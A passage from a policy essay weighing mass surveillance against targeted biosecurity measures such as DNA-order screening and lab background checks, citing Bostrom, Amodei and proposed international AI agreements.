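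Bostrom suggests building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone could later put it to full use. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one that governments would otherwise rush to build during a crisis. He may be right, but frightened governments could also take over the careful system and remove its safeguards, which would be much faster than building their own.

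He hopes better design could reduce this danger. Under what he calls *structured transparency*, the system would work only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information they needed. Nielsen, who wants to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions, has sketched a related idea called "provably beneficial surveillance". Cryptography could enforce some of these rules, but it couldn't keep the parties independent, and a government that appointed all of them would control every permission.

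Amodei is firmer, calling domestic mass surveillance with AI "entirely illegitimate" and supporting new laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, to limit it. He thinks the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without breaking the constitution, and that AI has made it practical to analyse them. He also warns that overreacting to terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state". He therefore relies on other measures to stop the few, even though he considers the danger from these people serious.

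### Watching a few things instead of everyone

Governments could monitor the things an attacker needs and leave most people alone. Bostrom recommends starting with such measures, particularly in biology. Governments could restrict machines that make DNA to a small number of closely monitored companies, which would make it to order. Suppliers could check who their customers are, and laboratories could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous organisms.

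| Measure | Whom it might stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking orders for synthetic DNA | Someone who needs a supplier to make a known pathogen's DNA | New dangers that aren't on any list, and suppliers that don't check |
| Identifying customers for equipment | Someone with no plausible reason to buy it | Attackers with real jobs or false identities, and attacks that need only ordinary equipment |
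| Background checks in laboratories | Staff with a known history of violence or extremism | People with clean records, and anyone working elsewhere |
| Freedom tags only for people on a watch list | Someone who has already attracted attention | Someone who hasn't |

Even the easiest of these measures has large gaps. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that no federal rule required American companies to check DNA orders for pathogens, and cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He supports mandatory checks, but only as an addition to guardrails on AI. The United States tightened background checks after the 2001 anthrax attacks, but Bostrom points out that attackers can go to countries with laxer rules, and that the checks still focus on access to samples when information and technology increasingly matter more.

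Better enforcement could fix some of these problems, and it would restrict freedom far less than a panopticon. Most people never order DNA, and a company that orders it every week can tolerate an inspection. The checks would also work whether an attacker's advice came from an AI with safeguards, an AI without them or a human expert.

But targeted monitoring protects only against attacks that need something unusual. No inspector could have watched everyone who owned the ingredients for Bostrom's easy nukes. If AI found a recipe for ruin that used equally common things, or an attacker used a hostile AI that needed only computers, there would be no short list of materials to control. Bostrom accepts that his targeted measures cover only some scenarios and might be temporary. They are still worth having because they apply to biological attacks, the most plausible route anyone has described.

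They also work better if every country adopts them. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, mostly about keeping AI under human control and making developers disclose and manage its risks. Only the last mentions deliberate misuse by outsiders. It says AI should be "kept out of the hands of bad actors" but doesn't explain how. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. Common rules for DNA suppliers might be easier to agree on than control of AI as a whole, since no government gains if a lone attacker starts a pandemic.
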